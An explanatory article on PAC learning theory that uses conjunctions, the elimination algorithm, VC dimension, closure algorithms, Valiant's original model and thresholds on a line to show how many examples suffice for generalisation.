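# Learning conjunctions and threshold functions from examples: PAC learning as a toy model of generalisation

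## What it means to learn a rule from examples

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical theory of when a rule that fits the examples seen so far will also fit new ones. Leslie Valiant introduced it in 1984, and it became a foundation of computational learning theory, which studies how much data and computing time a machine needs to learn. Textbooks usually begin with simple rules that output yes or no. A conjunction outputs yes exactly when all its conditions hold, such as a loan rule that requires the applicant to be an adult, have an income and have no unpaid debts. A threshold function outputs yes when a score is high enough, and the term has two meanings. A threshold on a line compares a single number with a cut-off, as a thermostat does. A linear threshold function, or halfspace, compares a weighted sum of n inputs with a cut-off, as a single artificial neuron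 does. These rules are a toy model of generalisation, the ability of a trained system to do well on new data, because they are simple enough for mathematicians to prove how many examples suffice and why.

Fitting the examples does not guarantee generalisation. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of predicting from colour and softness whether a papaya is tasty. One possible rule gives each papaya the label of an identical one already tasted, or "not tasty" if there is none. This rule makes no mistakes on the training data. But colour and softness vary continuously, so a new papaya practically never matches an old one exactly, and if half of all papayas are tasty, the rule is wrong about half the time.

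### Examples, error and the PAC guarantee

An example is an input x together with its label, yes or no. The theory assumes that some true rule c produces the labels, and that c belongs to a known set of rules, the concept class. Inputs come from a probability distribution D, which fixes how often each kind of input turns up and which the learner does not know. The learner is an algorithm. It receives m examples, each an independent draw from D with its correct label, and outputs a rule h, the hypothesis. The error of h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from the same distribution:

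err(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], with x drawn from D.

The learner cannot compute this number, because it knows neither D nor c. It can compute only the training error, the fraction of the m examples that h gets wrong.

No finite sample can make the error zero with certainty. A sample may miss some rare kind of input, so the definition tolerates a small error ε. A sample may also be wildly unrepresentative: if 70% of the papayas are tasty, there is still some chance that every one the traveller bought was not. The definition therefore also tolerates a small probability δ that the whole procedure fails. A concept class is PAC learnable if there are a learner and a number m(ε, δ) such that, for every true rule c in the class, every distribution D, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, m(ε, δ) or more examples are enough to give

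Pr[err(h) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the random draw of the training sample. "Approximately correct" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. The smallest m(ε, δ) that meets this guarantee is the sample complexity of the class. All later numerical examples use ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, which means the learned rule has error of at most 5% with probability at least 99%.

One sample size can serve every distribution D, even one concentrated on the most awkward inputs, because training and test examples both come from D. Mohri's *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets* lists both conditions together. If D almost never produces some kind of input, the learner will probably not see it in training, but it will also seldom meet it afterwards, so mistakes on it add little to the error. The assumption that training and test examples share a distribution can be relaxed slightly. In an exercise in Shalev-Shwartz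 and Ben-David, each training input comes from a different distribution, and the same guarantee holds for error measured on the average of those distributions. It does not hold for a test distribution unrelated to that average.

### A finite list of rules

Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set H of rules that includes the true one. The simplest strategy is to output any rule in H that makes no mistakes on the training data. A learner that always does this is called consistent, and a short argument bounds the number of examples it needs.

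We call a rule bad if its error is above ε. A fixed bad rule agrees with the true label on a single random example with probability less than 1 − ε. The m examples are independent, so it agrees on all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). With ε = 0.05 and m = 100, the probability is at most about 0.006.

That settles the matter for one rule, but the learner picks from all the survivors, and with a thousand bad rules a few might well get through 100 examples by luck. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). There are at most |H| bad rules, where |H| is the number of rules in H, so the probability that any bad rule survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). If none survives, whatever the consistent learner outputs has error at most ε. It remains to make |H|e^(−εm) no larger than δ,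 and solving for m gives

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For a class of 1,000 rules this comes to 231 examples, and for a class of a million rules to 369. The number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the class size, so very large classes remain learnable. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call it a "reasonably mild restriction" to consider only predictors that a C++ program of at most a billion bits can implement, and for that class the formula gives roughly 14 billion examples. Halving δ to gain confidence adds only 14 examples, whatever the class, but halving ε to gain accuracy doubles the total.

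The argument does not depend on how the learner chooses among the rules that fit the examples, so it applies to every consistent learner and cannot explain why one might do better than another.

### Why some restriction is necessary

Suppose each input consists of n yes-or-no values, such as the answers to a questionnaire with n questions, and H contains every possible rule. There are 2^n possible inputs and each can have either label, so H has 2^(2^n) members. The logarithm of this number is still of order 2^n, so the formula gives a sample size of order 2^n, as Mohri points out for this "universal concept class". For ten questions it gives 14,288 examples, although there are only 1,024 possible sets of answers.

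An upper bound that large does not prove that learning is hard, since a better argument might lower it, but the no-free-lunch theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David does. For any learner, and any sample size m below half the number of possible inputs, there is a rule and a distribution for which the learner's output has error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. With 20 questions, any learner given fewer than 524,288 examples therefore fails in this way for some rule and distribution.

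The proof uses a uniform distribution over 2m inputs, so a sample of m examples leaves at least half of them unseen. For any unseen input, the possible rules can be paired so that the two rules in each pair differ only on that input. Both rules produce the same training data, so the learner gives the same output for both and is wrong about the unseen input for exactly one of them. Averaged over all rules, the learner is wrong on half of the unseen inputs, so its average error is at least 1/4. For at least one rule, the learner's average error over samples must be at least 1/4, which implies an error of 1/8 or more with probability at least 1/7.

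A learner that started from a small class containing the right rule would do well on that same rule and distribution. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. In PAC theory, this bias is usually a restricted class of rules, such as conjunctions or halfspaces, that someone has to choose before seeing the data.

### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

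The counting formula does not apply to infinite classes, such as thresholds on a line, which have infinitely many possible cut-offs. It also tends to overestimate how many examples are needed, because the union bound adds up the chances that each bad rule survives as if no two could survive the same sample, when nearly identical rules mostly survive the same ones. A better measure of a class's size is the number of different ways it can label a given set of points.

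Around 1970, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced a number that measures how rich a class of rules is. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points yes or no, some rule in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension d of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. In the class of intervals, for example, each rule gives yes for numbers between two end points and no elsewhere. An interval can cover both of the points 1 and 2, only the first, only the second, or neither, so the class shatters the pair. It cannot shatter any three points, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one, which rules out the labelling yes, no, yes. The VC dimension of intervals is therefore 2, although there are infinitely many of them.

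In that example d equals the number of adjustable parameters, which are the two end points. This is common but not always true. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class with a single parameter θ and infinite VC dimension, whose rule depends on whether sin(θx) is positive. With a large enough θ, the wave oscillates fast enough to match any labels on suitably chosen points.

Shattering brings back the no-free-lunch argument. On a shattered set the class imposes no restriction at all, and labels on half the points carry no information about the other half. A class with infinite VC dimension is therefore not PAC learnable. The converse also holds, and Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, attached numbers to it. Under a mild technical condition on the class, every consistent learner that outputs rules from a class of VC dimension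 d succeeds once m is at least the larger of

(4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε).

*A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, 1989) proved that every learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples when d is at least 2, ε at most 1/8 and δ at most 1/100. Combined with an earlier bound, this means that a learner needs at least on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, even if it has unlimited computing power and may output rules from outside the class.

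Their construction takes d shattered points, gives one of them nearly all the probability, and spreads the remaining probability of 8ε evenly over the other d − 1. A sample of (d − 1)/(32ε) examples lands on these rare points about (d − 1)/4 times, which usually leaves at least half of them unseen. The learner can only guess the labels of the unseen points, and on average half of its guesses are wrong. The average error is therefore about 2ε, twice what the definition allows.

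Both bounds on the sample size grow in proportion to d and, apart from a logarithm, to 1/ε, but they are poor estimates of its actual value. For d = 1,000 the lower bound gives 625 examples and the upper bound about 1.28 million. For intervals the upper bound gives 2,568, but Blumer and colleagues also analyse a learner that outputs the smallest interval containing all the positive examples, and their formula for it gives 212. Their own lower bound shows that no learner can succeed with fewer than 88.

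For finite classes, counting the rules often gives a smaller bound on the number of examples needed than the VC dimension does. Shattering d points requires 2^d different rules, so the VC dimension of a class H is at most log₂|H|. A class of 1,000 rules therefore has VC dimension at most 9. The VC bound for such a class can be as high as 11,553 examples, while counting gives 231.

The two bounds differ in order of growth by a factor of log(1/ε). Ehrenfeucht and colleagues cite a proof that for some classes, certain consistent learners need this extra factor. So a learner that merely fits the data can use slightly more examples than necessary. Later researchers found learners that match the lower bound up to a constant factor.

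### When no rule in the class is perfect

Everything so far assumes that some rule in the class is always right, which is called the realizable setting. Real data seldom oblige. Two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different, and the true pattern may not be an interval, a conjunction or anything else on the learner's list. In the agnostic setting D is a distribution over inputs and labels together, with no assumption about how they relate, and the learner competes with the best rule available:

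err(h) ≤ (lowest error of any rule in H) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

If the best rule in the class is wrong 10% of the time, success at ε = 0.05 means an error rate of at most 15%. A larger class may contain a more accurate rule, but the learner then needs more examples to find it.

A consistent rule may no longer exist, so the natural strategy is to output the rule with the lowest training error. This works if training error is a reliable guide to true error. It is reliable for a single rule fixed before the data arrive, because Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, shows that the two errors differ by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). But the learner chooses its rule by how well it fits the data, so, as Mohri stresses, the inequality does not apply to the rule it outputs. The papaya memoriser is an extreme example, since its training error is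 zero only because it memorised the sample.

The remedy is to ask for more than accuracy on one rule. Uniform convergence is the situation in which training error is close to true error for every rule in the class at once. Suppose the two are within ε/2 of each other throughout the class. Then the chosen rule's true error exceeds its training error by at most ε/2. Its training error is no higher than that of the best rule, and the best rule's training error exceeds its true error by at most another ε/2. The chosen rule is thus within ε of the best. For a finite class the union bound over Hoeffding's inequality shows that

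m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε²

examples are enough. For 1,000 rules this is 9,765 examples, where the realizable setting required 231.

Agnostic learning needs more examples than realizable learning because its sample complexity grows as 1/ε² rather than 1/ε. In the realizable setting, one mistake is enough to eliminate a rule, and a rule with 5% error makes a mistake about once in 20 examples. In the agnostic setting, the learner may have to tell a rule with 30% error from one with 35%. It can do so only by comparing how often each rule errs on the m examples it has seen, and the random fluctuations in those frequencies shrink in proportion to 1/√m. For a class of VC dimension d, the agnostic sample complexity is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², with upper and lower bounds that match up to constants.

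A learner can need the larger, agnostic number of examples even when the labels are not random, because the fixed rule that determines them may lie outside its class. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this setting. It reports an earlier result that, for every d, some class of VC dimension d still requires on the order of d/ε² examples. Other classes need only on the order of 1/ε.

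For a class of rules with yes-or-no outputs, uniform convergence, learnability in the realizable setting, learnability in the agnostic setting and finite VC dimension are equivalent. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. The equivalence concerns guarantees that hold for every distribution, so a learner may still do well on a particular distribution when uniform convergence fails.

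### Enough examples and enough time

None of these bounds provides a practical algorithm for large classes of rules. To show that a consistent learner exists, Blumer and colleagues list the rules in the class in some order and take the first one that fits the sample. A computer can do that immediately for 1,000 rules. For a class of 2^100 rules, the counting formula requires only 1,479 examples, but a computer testing a billion rules a second would need about forty trillion years to go through them all.

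"Efficiently learnable" therefore means that the number of examples needed grows at most polynomially in the number of inputs n, 1/ε and 1/δ, and that an algorithm can find a good rule in polynomial time. Valiant's original definition included both requirements, but many later authors, including Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, use "PAC learning" for the first alone. Blumer and colleagues showed that when the learner must output a rule from the concept class itself, efficient learning is possible exactly when the VC dimension grows polynomially with n and some polynomial-time algorithm, possibly randomised, finds a consistent rule.

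Learning is proper if the hypothesis must belong to the concept class and improper if it may be any rule. The lower bound on the number of examples applies to both. Improper learning can take less computation, because a consistent rule may be easier to find in a larger class than in the original one, but the learner then needs whatever extra examples the larger class requires.

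## Conjunctions: a rule that requires several conditions at once

With 100 yes-or-no inputs there are about 5 × 10^47 conjunctions, because each input can appear in the rule as it is, appear negated, or not appear at all. A computer cannot try them one by one, but a simple algorithm finds a conjunction that fits the training data in a single pass, using only the examples labelled yes.

### The elimination algorithm

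Write the inputs as x1 to xn, each equal to 1 (yes) or 0 (no). The conditions in a conjunction are literals. A literal is an input or its negation, so there are 2n of them. An example with the label yes is a positive example. The elimination algorithm, a special case of a method in Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), has three steps:

1. Start with the conjunction of all 2n literals. It contains both x1 and not-x1, so it outputs no on every input.
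2. For each positive example, delete every literal that is false in it. Skip the negative examples.
3. Output the conjunction of the literals that remain.

Suppose n = 4 and the true rule is "x1 and not-x3". The string 1100 stands for x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = 0, x4 = 0. If 1100 is the first positive example, the algorithm deletes not-x1, not-x2, x3 and x4, which are false in it, and keeps x1, x2, not-x3 and not-x4. If the next positive example is 1001, the algorithm deletes x2 and not-x4, leaving the true rule. If the next one is 1101 instead, the algorithm deletes only not-x4. Because x2 equals 1 in both examples, the algorithm cannot tell that it is irrelevant, and the output is "x1 and x2 and not-x3".

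The extra literal makes the output wrong only on 1000 and 1001. How much this matters depends on the distribution D. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, the error is 12.5%. If D produces one of these two inputs only once in a thousand draws, the error is 0.1%. Valiant remarked that even polynomially many positive examples cannot reliably determine a single conjunction exactly.

The first positive example removes one literal from each pair xi and not-xi, which leaves a rule that only that example satisfies. Each later positive example removes the literals for the inputs on which it differs from the first. The final rule lists the inputs that had the same value in every positive example. Juba and Everett (2015) point out in *Lecture 02* that this takes on the order of mn steps for m examples with n inputs. UW-Madison's lecture slides, *Learning Theory Part 1*, present the same algorithm under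 the name FIND-S.

### Why it never outputs a wrong yes

The rule the algorithm learns can be wrong only by outputting no where the true rule outputs yes. Every literal of the true rule is true in every positive example, so the algorithm never deletes one. The learned rule therefore contains all of the true rule's literals, perhaps with some extra ones, and any input that satisfies it also satisfies the true rule.

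This argument involves no probability. It holds for every sample, however small or unrepresentative, and for all 2^n inputs, including those that D never produces. It also shows that the output is no on every negative example, so the algorithm can skip those examples and still be a consistent learner. Probability matters only for how often the output is a mistaken no.

The argument works only if the true rule is a conjunction and the labels are correct. A single negative example mislabelled as positive can make the learner permanently delete a literal of the true rule.

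Other consistent learners do not have this property. After the positive examples 1100 and 1101, the rule "x1" also fits the data, as does the empty conjunction, which has no literals and always outputs yes. A learner that chose "x1" would wrongly output yes on 1010. A mirrored version of elimination learns disjunctions, which output yes when at least one literal is true. It starts with all 2n literals and deletes each one that is true in some negative example, and it errs only by wrongly outputting yes.

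### How many examples are enough

The usual textbook proof follows the literals one at a time. For a literal z, let p(z) be the probability that a fresh example is positive and z is false in it. This is the probability that one example causes the algorithm to delete z. It also measures the harm that z does if it stays, because the output h is wrong on an input only when that input is positive and some literal still in h is false in it. By the union bound,

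err(h) ≤ the sum of p(z) over all literals z in h.

Call a literal bad if p(z) is greater than ε/(2n). There are at most 2n literals in h, so if none of them is bad, the error is at most ε. A given bad literal survives m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε/(2n))^m, which is at most e^(−εm/(2n)). There are at most 2n bad literals, so the probability that any of them survives is at most 2n·e^(−εm/(2n)). This is no larger than δ when

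m ≥ (2n/ε) ln(2n/δ).

Juba and Everett state the theorem with n/ε in place of 2n/ε, although their proof uses 2n/ε. The smaller figure is still correct for n ≥ 2, and can be proved by calling a literal z bad if p(z) is greater than ε/n. After a positive example has arrived, at most n literals remain, so if none is bad, their p(z) values sum to at most ε. If no positive example has arrived, the output is wrong exactly on the positive inputs, whose total probability is p(x1) + p(not-x1). If neither of these literals is bad, that sum is at most 2ε/n, which is at most ε when n ≥ 2.

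Because elimination is a consistent learner, the counting argument for finite classes applies to it too. There are 3^n conjunctions if we leave out the contradictory ones, all of which are the same always-no rule and add only one to the count. The number of examples that suffice is therefore

m ≥ (n ln 3 + ln(1/δ))/ε.

For n = 10, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 as before, the literal-by-literal bound gives 3,041 examples and the counting bound gives 312. For n = 100 they give 39,614 and 2,290.

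Both formulas describe the same algorithm on the same data, so the difference comes entirely from the literal-by-literal proof. That proof gives each literal an equal share of the permitted error and requires enough examples to remove every literal that exceeds its share. If many literals exceed their share only slightly, each is false in a positive example about once in 2n/ε draws, and removing all of them takes about ln(2n) times as many draws. The guarantee does not require removing them all, since the total error can be below ε while several remain. The counting proof treats the output as a single rule. As long as that rule's error exceeds ε, each new example has a probability greater than ε of contradicting it, however the error is divided among the literals.

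### The VC dimension and the fewest possible examples

To find out how much further the number could fall, we need the VC dimension of conjunctions, which is at least n. Take the n inputs that contain exactly one 0, and let u_i be the one whose 0 is in position i. For any subset of these inputs, the conjunction of the literals x_i for every u_i outside the subset outputs yes on the subset and no on the rest, because x_i is false in u_i and true in all the others. The class therefore shatters these n inputs.

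Natschläger and Schmitt, in *Exact VC-Dimension of Boolean Monomials*, gave a short proof that the class shatters no set of more than n points when n ≥ 2. Suppose it shattered n + 1 points. Then for each point, some conjunction would output no on that point and yes on all the others, so it would contain a literal that is false on that point and true on the others. This gives n + 1 literals over n inputs, so two of them concern the same input. If the two literals are identical, the literal is false on two points, but it should be false on only one. If one is the negation of the other, one of them is false on any third point, where both should be true. The VC dimension is therefore exactly n. The third point exists only because n ≥ 2. When n = 1, the class shatters the set of both possible points, so its VC dimension is 2.

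With d = n, the lower bound that Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved for every learner becomes (n − 1)/(32ε).

| Number of examples (ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01) | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough, literal by literal: (2n/ε) ln(2n/δ) | 3,041 | 39,614 |
| Enough, by counting rules: (n ln 3 + ln(1/δ))/ε | 312 | 2,290 |
| Necessary for any learner: (n − 1)/(32ε) | 6 | 62 |

At n = 100 the counting bound is 37 times the lower bound. Both bounds grow in proportion to n/ε, so their ratio approaches a constant as n grows, and we know how the number of examples needed grows but not its exact value. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues used conjunctions to illustrate the general principle that counting gives the best possible order of growth whenever ln|H| is of the same order as the VC dimension.

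Much of the gap comes from the lower bound. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues wrote that they had made no serious attempt to optimise the constant 32. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) improved it by a factor of 8/3, which raises the figure for n = 100 from 62 to 165. Blumer and colleagues' minimum of 88 examples for intervals is already above 62, and it applies to conjunctions too because it depends only on ε and δ. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues also show that for any learner with fewer than (d − 1)/(2eε) examples, where e ≈ 2.718, there are a rule and a distribution for which the expected error is at least ε. For n = 100 this threshold is 364 examples.

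A direct calculation gives a higher minimum for the elimination algorithm itself. Let the true rule be the empty conjunction. Let D give probability 1/700 to each of the 100 inputs u_i, where u_i has its only 0 in position i, and the remaining 6/7 to the all-ones input. The algorithm deletes x_i only when it receives u_i, and until then it wrongly answers no on u_i. After 700 examples, each u_i is missing from the sample with probability (1 − 1/700)^700, or about 0.368. On average about 37 of the 100 are missing, which makes the expected error about 5.25%, and the error exceeds 5% in more than half of all samples. So for n = 100 elimination needs more than 700 examples, and 2,290 are enough.

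The reasoning of Natschläger and Schmitt's proof also gives an upper bound on elimination's average error. Call a positive example critical if the output would change without it. A critical example must be the only positive example in which some literal is false. If there were n + 1 critical examples, two of these literals would concern the same input, and the same contradiction would follow. A sample therefore has at most n critical examples when n ≥ 2. Now draw m + 1 examples, set one aside at random and train on the other m. The output can be wrong on the remaining example only if that example is critical in the full set, which has probability at most n/(m + 1). So for every distribution,

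expected error after m examples ≤ n/(m + 1).

This is at most 5% for n = 100 and m = 1,999. The bound is also close to the best possible for this algorithm, because if each u_i has probability 1/m, as in the calculation with 700 examples, the expected error is about n/(em), which is smaller by a factor of only about 2.7.

### The smallest rule that fits

Elimination is one case of a method that works for many intersection-closed classes, including infinite ones. A class is intersection-closed if, for any two of its rules, it also contains the rule that outputs yes exactly where both do. Conjunctions have this property, because pooling the literals of two conjunctions gives another conjunction. Axis-parallel boxes, the many-dimensional version of intervals, also have it, because the overlap of two boxes is a box. Halfspaces do not, because the overlap of two halfspaces is usually a wedge.

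For an intersection-closed class, the closure algorithm takes all the rules that output yes on every positive example, and outputs yes only where all of them do. For conjunctions, this gives the same result as elimination. A conjunction that fits the positive examples can contain only literals that are true in all of them. Elimination keeps every such literal, so its conjunction outputs yes only where all the fitting conjunctions do. As with elimination, the closure algorithm never wrongly outputs yes, because the true rule is one of the rules that fit.

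The number of examples a learner needs can depend on which of the fitting rules it chooses. The general upper bound for consistent learners exceeds the lower bound by a factor of order ln(1/ε), and Auer and Ortner, in *A New PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, show how a poor choice can increase the number of examples needed by this factor. In their example, there are d/ε equally likely points, the class contains every rule that outputs yes on at most d of them, and the true rule outputs no everywhere. The closure algorithm outputs the smallest rule that fits, so it is right from the start. A learner that outputs the largest rule that fits will output yes on d unseen points, so its error stays at ε until fewer than d points remain unseen. This takes on the order of (d/ε) ln(1/ε) examples, because late draws mostly repeat earlier points.

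Auer and Ortner proved in 2007 that the closure algorithm needs at most on the order of (d ln d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples for any intersection-closed class. They removed the factor ln d for classes with a further combinatorial property, and left open whether it could go in general. Darnstädt (2014), in *The Optimal PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, showed that it could. For every intersection-closed class, the closure algorithm succeeds with on the order of

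(d + ln(1/δ))/ε

examples, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, reached the same order with constants about 15 times smaller for large d. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error after m examples is at most (21d + 16 ln(3/δ))/m.

Hanneke's proof relies on the closure algorithm never making new errors as it sees more examples. Its only mistakes are answering no when the correct answer is yes, and each new positive example can only enlarge the set of inputs on which it answers yes, so the region where it is wrong can only shrink. An arbitrary consistent learner could switch to a very different rule that is wrong in new places. Suppose that after the first m/2 examples, the closure algorithm's error region already has probability of order d/m. Leaving δ aside, the second half of the sample will then have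 on the order of d examples inside that region. The final error region lies within it and contains none of those examples. The proof applies the general bound inside the region, where the sample size is only a constant multiple of d. The logarithm in that bound is of the sample size divided by d, so it is now a constant.

Darnstädt's proof uses the region where the rules that still fit the data disagree. The closure algorithm outputs yes only when all of these rules do, so it is wrong on every positive input where any two of them disagree. Among positive inputs, the region of disagreement is therefore no larger than the error of the one rule the algorithm outputs. Darnstädt's bound contains the logarithm of a constant times the ratio between these two quantities. The ratio is 1, so the logarithm is a constant.

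For conjunctions, this theorem does not improve on the counting bound, which already has order (n + ln(1/δ))/ε and holds for every consistent learner of conjunctions, including one that outputs the largest rule that fits. The counting bound also has smaller constants: for n = 100, it gives 2,290 examples, while Hanneke's formula gives 43,826. The theorem matters for infinite classes such as boxes, where counting is impossible. For conjunctions, it provides a second explanation of the same result, based on the choice of the smallest rule instead of the size of the class.

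### What Valiant proposed in 1984

Conjunctions were the simplest case in Valiant's paper, and its model of learning differed slightly from what is now called PAC learning. Valiant's learner could call two routines. EXAMPLES returned only positive examples, drawn at random from an arbitrary distribution over the positive inputs. ORACLE took any input the learner chose and returned whether it was positive. Valiant suggested that in a real system the oracle might be a human expert or a database of past observations.

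The learner had to output, in polynomial time, a rule from the class that never outputs yes where the true rule outputs no. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the rule also had to output yes on all but a fraction 1/h of the positive distribution. Here h served as both 1/ε and 1/δ, and Valiant noted that two separate parameters would be more precise. Valiant ruled out wrong yeses because the classes in the paper could be learned without them, and described how a second distribution, over negative inputs, would allow for them.

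Valiant's inputs could also leave some variables blank. Such an input counted as positive only if every way of filling in the blanks satisfied the rule. Valiant wanted the resources needed for learning to depend on the variables specified in natural examples, even if an enormous number of others were available.

The main result for positive examples alone concerned k-CNF formulas, which are conjunctions whose conditions may themselves be short alternatives, such as "(employed or retired) and (owner or guarantor)". Each condition, or clause, joins at most k literals with "or", so an ordinary conjunction is the case k = 1. Valiant's algorithm starts with every possible clause of at most k literals and deletes each clause that contains no true literal in some positive example. The clauses take the place of the literals, and the same argument rules out wrong yeses. There are about 20,000 possible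 clauses for n = 100 and k = 2, and for any fixed k the number grows only polynomially with n. Valiant imagined a robot that can recognise elephants by such a formula and passes the skill on to other robots just by calling out "elephant" whenever one appears.

To bound the number of examples, Valiant considered an urn that contains S kinds of marble in unknown proportions. Let L(h, S) be the smallest number of independent trials, each with a probability of success of at least 1/h, for which the probability of fewer than S successes is below 1/h. Suppose someone draws L(h, S) marbles, and the kinds that have not come up still make up at least 1/h of the urn. Then every draw had a probability of at least 1/h of producing a new kind, and yet fewer than S draws did so. By the definition of L, the probability of this is below 1/h. Valiant proved that

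L(h, S) ≤ 2h(S + ln h).

For elimination, a success is an example that deletes at least one literal. There can be at most 2n successes, and while the error exceeds 1/h, each example is a success with probability greater than 1/h. So 2h(2n + ln h) examples are enough. With n = 100 and h = 20, which sets both ε and δ to 0.05, this gives 8,120 examples, compared with 33,177 from the textbook literal-by-literal proof and 2,258 from counting. Valiant's original argument avoids the textbook proof's factor of ln n because it counts deletions as they occur, whichever literals they remove.

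The oracle is useful for rules that elimination cannot handle. A monotone DNF formula joins several conjunctions with "or" and uses no negations, as in "(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4)". When EXAMPLES returns a positive input that the current output misses, Valiant's algorithm blanks out its variables one at a time, querying the oracle to check whether the input is still positive. The variables that it cannot blank out form one of the formula's conjunctions, which the algorithm adds to its output. A formula with s conjunctions over n variables requires at most sn oracle queries.

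### How Valiant's model differs from PAC learning

Later authors used negative as well as positive examples, allowed mistakes in both directions and dropped the oracle. In *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (May 2026), Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues worked out which classes are learnable in the original model. Their definition counts examples and oracle queries but, unlike Valiant's, does not limit computing time.

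Their answer is that the class is learnable if and only if every set of positive examples that fits some rule in the class can be certified with polynomially many questions to the oracle. Each question can depend on the earlier answers, and the answers must always leave only rules that output yes on the whole set. The learner can then forget the examples, because the answers certify that they are positive.

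Conjunctions satisfy this condition. Discarding non-critical examples one at a time until all those left are critical leaves at most n examples when n ≥ 2, and elimination gives the same output on them as on the full set. Once the oracle has confirmed these examples, any conjunction that is still possible outputs yes on the entire set. The questions need not depend on earlier answers, and all of them concern inputs from the sample. Hanneke and colleagues prove that this is always possible when learning can succeed without an oracle. Earlier researchers had shown that learning can succeed without an oracle exactly when the class still has polynomial VC dimension after all intersections of its rules are added. Adding them leaves the class of conjunctions unchanged, because an intersection of conjunctions is itself a conjunction.

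Valiant's model lies strictly between PAC learning and learning from positive examples alone. Every class learnable in Valiant's model has polynomial VC dimension, which is enough for PAC learning if computing time is ignored. But some very simple PAC-learnable classes are not learnable in Valiant's model. One such class contains the rule that outputs yes on all 2^n inputs and every rule that outputs no on exactly one input. Its VC dimension is 1 because no rule outputs no on two inputs. A PAC learner that has seen only positive examples can output "always yes" and will seldom be wrong. Valiant's learner must not output yes on the exceptional input. That input could be any it has not checked, and checking nearly all of them takes exponentially many questions.

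An oracle can also help with halfspaces. In the plane, intersections of halfspaces include all convex polygons, which can pick out any subset of any number of points on a circle. Adding intersections therefore makes the VC dimension infinite, so positive examples alone are not enough. Hanneke and colleagues show that a learner with an oracle can learn halfspaces over real-valued inputs, using a number of questions that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs and with log(1/ε). But if the inputs are Boolean, halfspaces are not learnable in Valiant's model even with an oracle. A halfspace can exclude any single corner of the cube of possible inputs, so the class includes every rule that accepts all inputs but one.

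The ban on wrong yeses is useful where a false acceptance does more harm than a false rejection. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) applies it to programs that check the step-by-step reasoning of language models. A language model can respond to a rejection by trying other steps until the checker accepts one, so a low error rate on typical reasoning offers little protection. In one setting, the learner sees random problems, each with one correct solution, and must find a checker that never accepts a faulty step but accepts most correct solutions to most problems. The paper's algorithm, which is the closure algorithm, accepts a step only if every checker in the class that fits the data accepts it. If the class is intersection-closed, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to its VC dimension. For finite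 classes in general, it can grow in proportion to the number of checkers, because in the worst case each example rules out only one more wrong checker. In ordinary PAC learning, it grows only with the logarithm of that number.

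## Thresholds on a line: infinitely many rules, few examples

Suppose patients have a disease exactly when the level of a protein in their blood reaches some cut-off a, and a scientist tries to find a from patients with a known diagnosis. The true rule is a threshold on a line. The counting bound does not apply because there are infinitely many possible cut-offs. Rounding the cut-offs to a grid makes the class finite, but the bound grows as the grid gets finer. With the 2^64 values that a computer can store in 64 bits, the bound is 980 examples. However, 93 examples are enough for every grid and for the whole real line.

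### Why a single interval is enough

The learner uses the smallest positive example as its cut-off, or always outputs no if it has seen no positive examples. This is the closure algorithm for thresholds, and like elimination it never wrongly outputs yes. The learned cut-off b cannot be below a, so the rule is wrong only on numbers x with a ≤ x < b.

These error regions all start at a, so they are nested: a higher b gives a region that contains all the smaller ones. Let I be the interval that starts at a and extends upwards just far enough to have probability ε. (If all the numbers from a upwards have total probability below ε, no output of this learner can have error above ε.) If a training example lands in I, it is positive, so the learned cut-off is no higher than that example and the error is at most ε. The learner can fail only if all m examples miss I. This has probability (1 − ε)^m,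 which is at most e^(−εm), so

m ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ)

examples are enough, or 93 in the standard case.

Unlike the counting proof, this argument accounts for the overlap between survival events. If any bad cut-off survives, the sample has missed I, so the probability that at least one survives is at most the probability that the sample misses I.

The bound is also close to exact. Using (1 − ε)^m itself instead of e^(−εm) reduces it from 93 examples to 90. If D is smooth, 89 examples leave a 1.04% chance of failure, which is slightly too high. No learner could do much better, because Blumer and colleagues' minimum of 88 examples also applies to thresholds.

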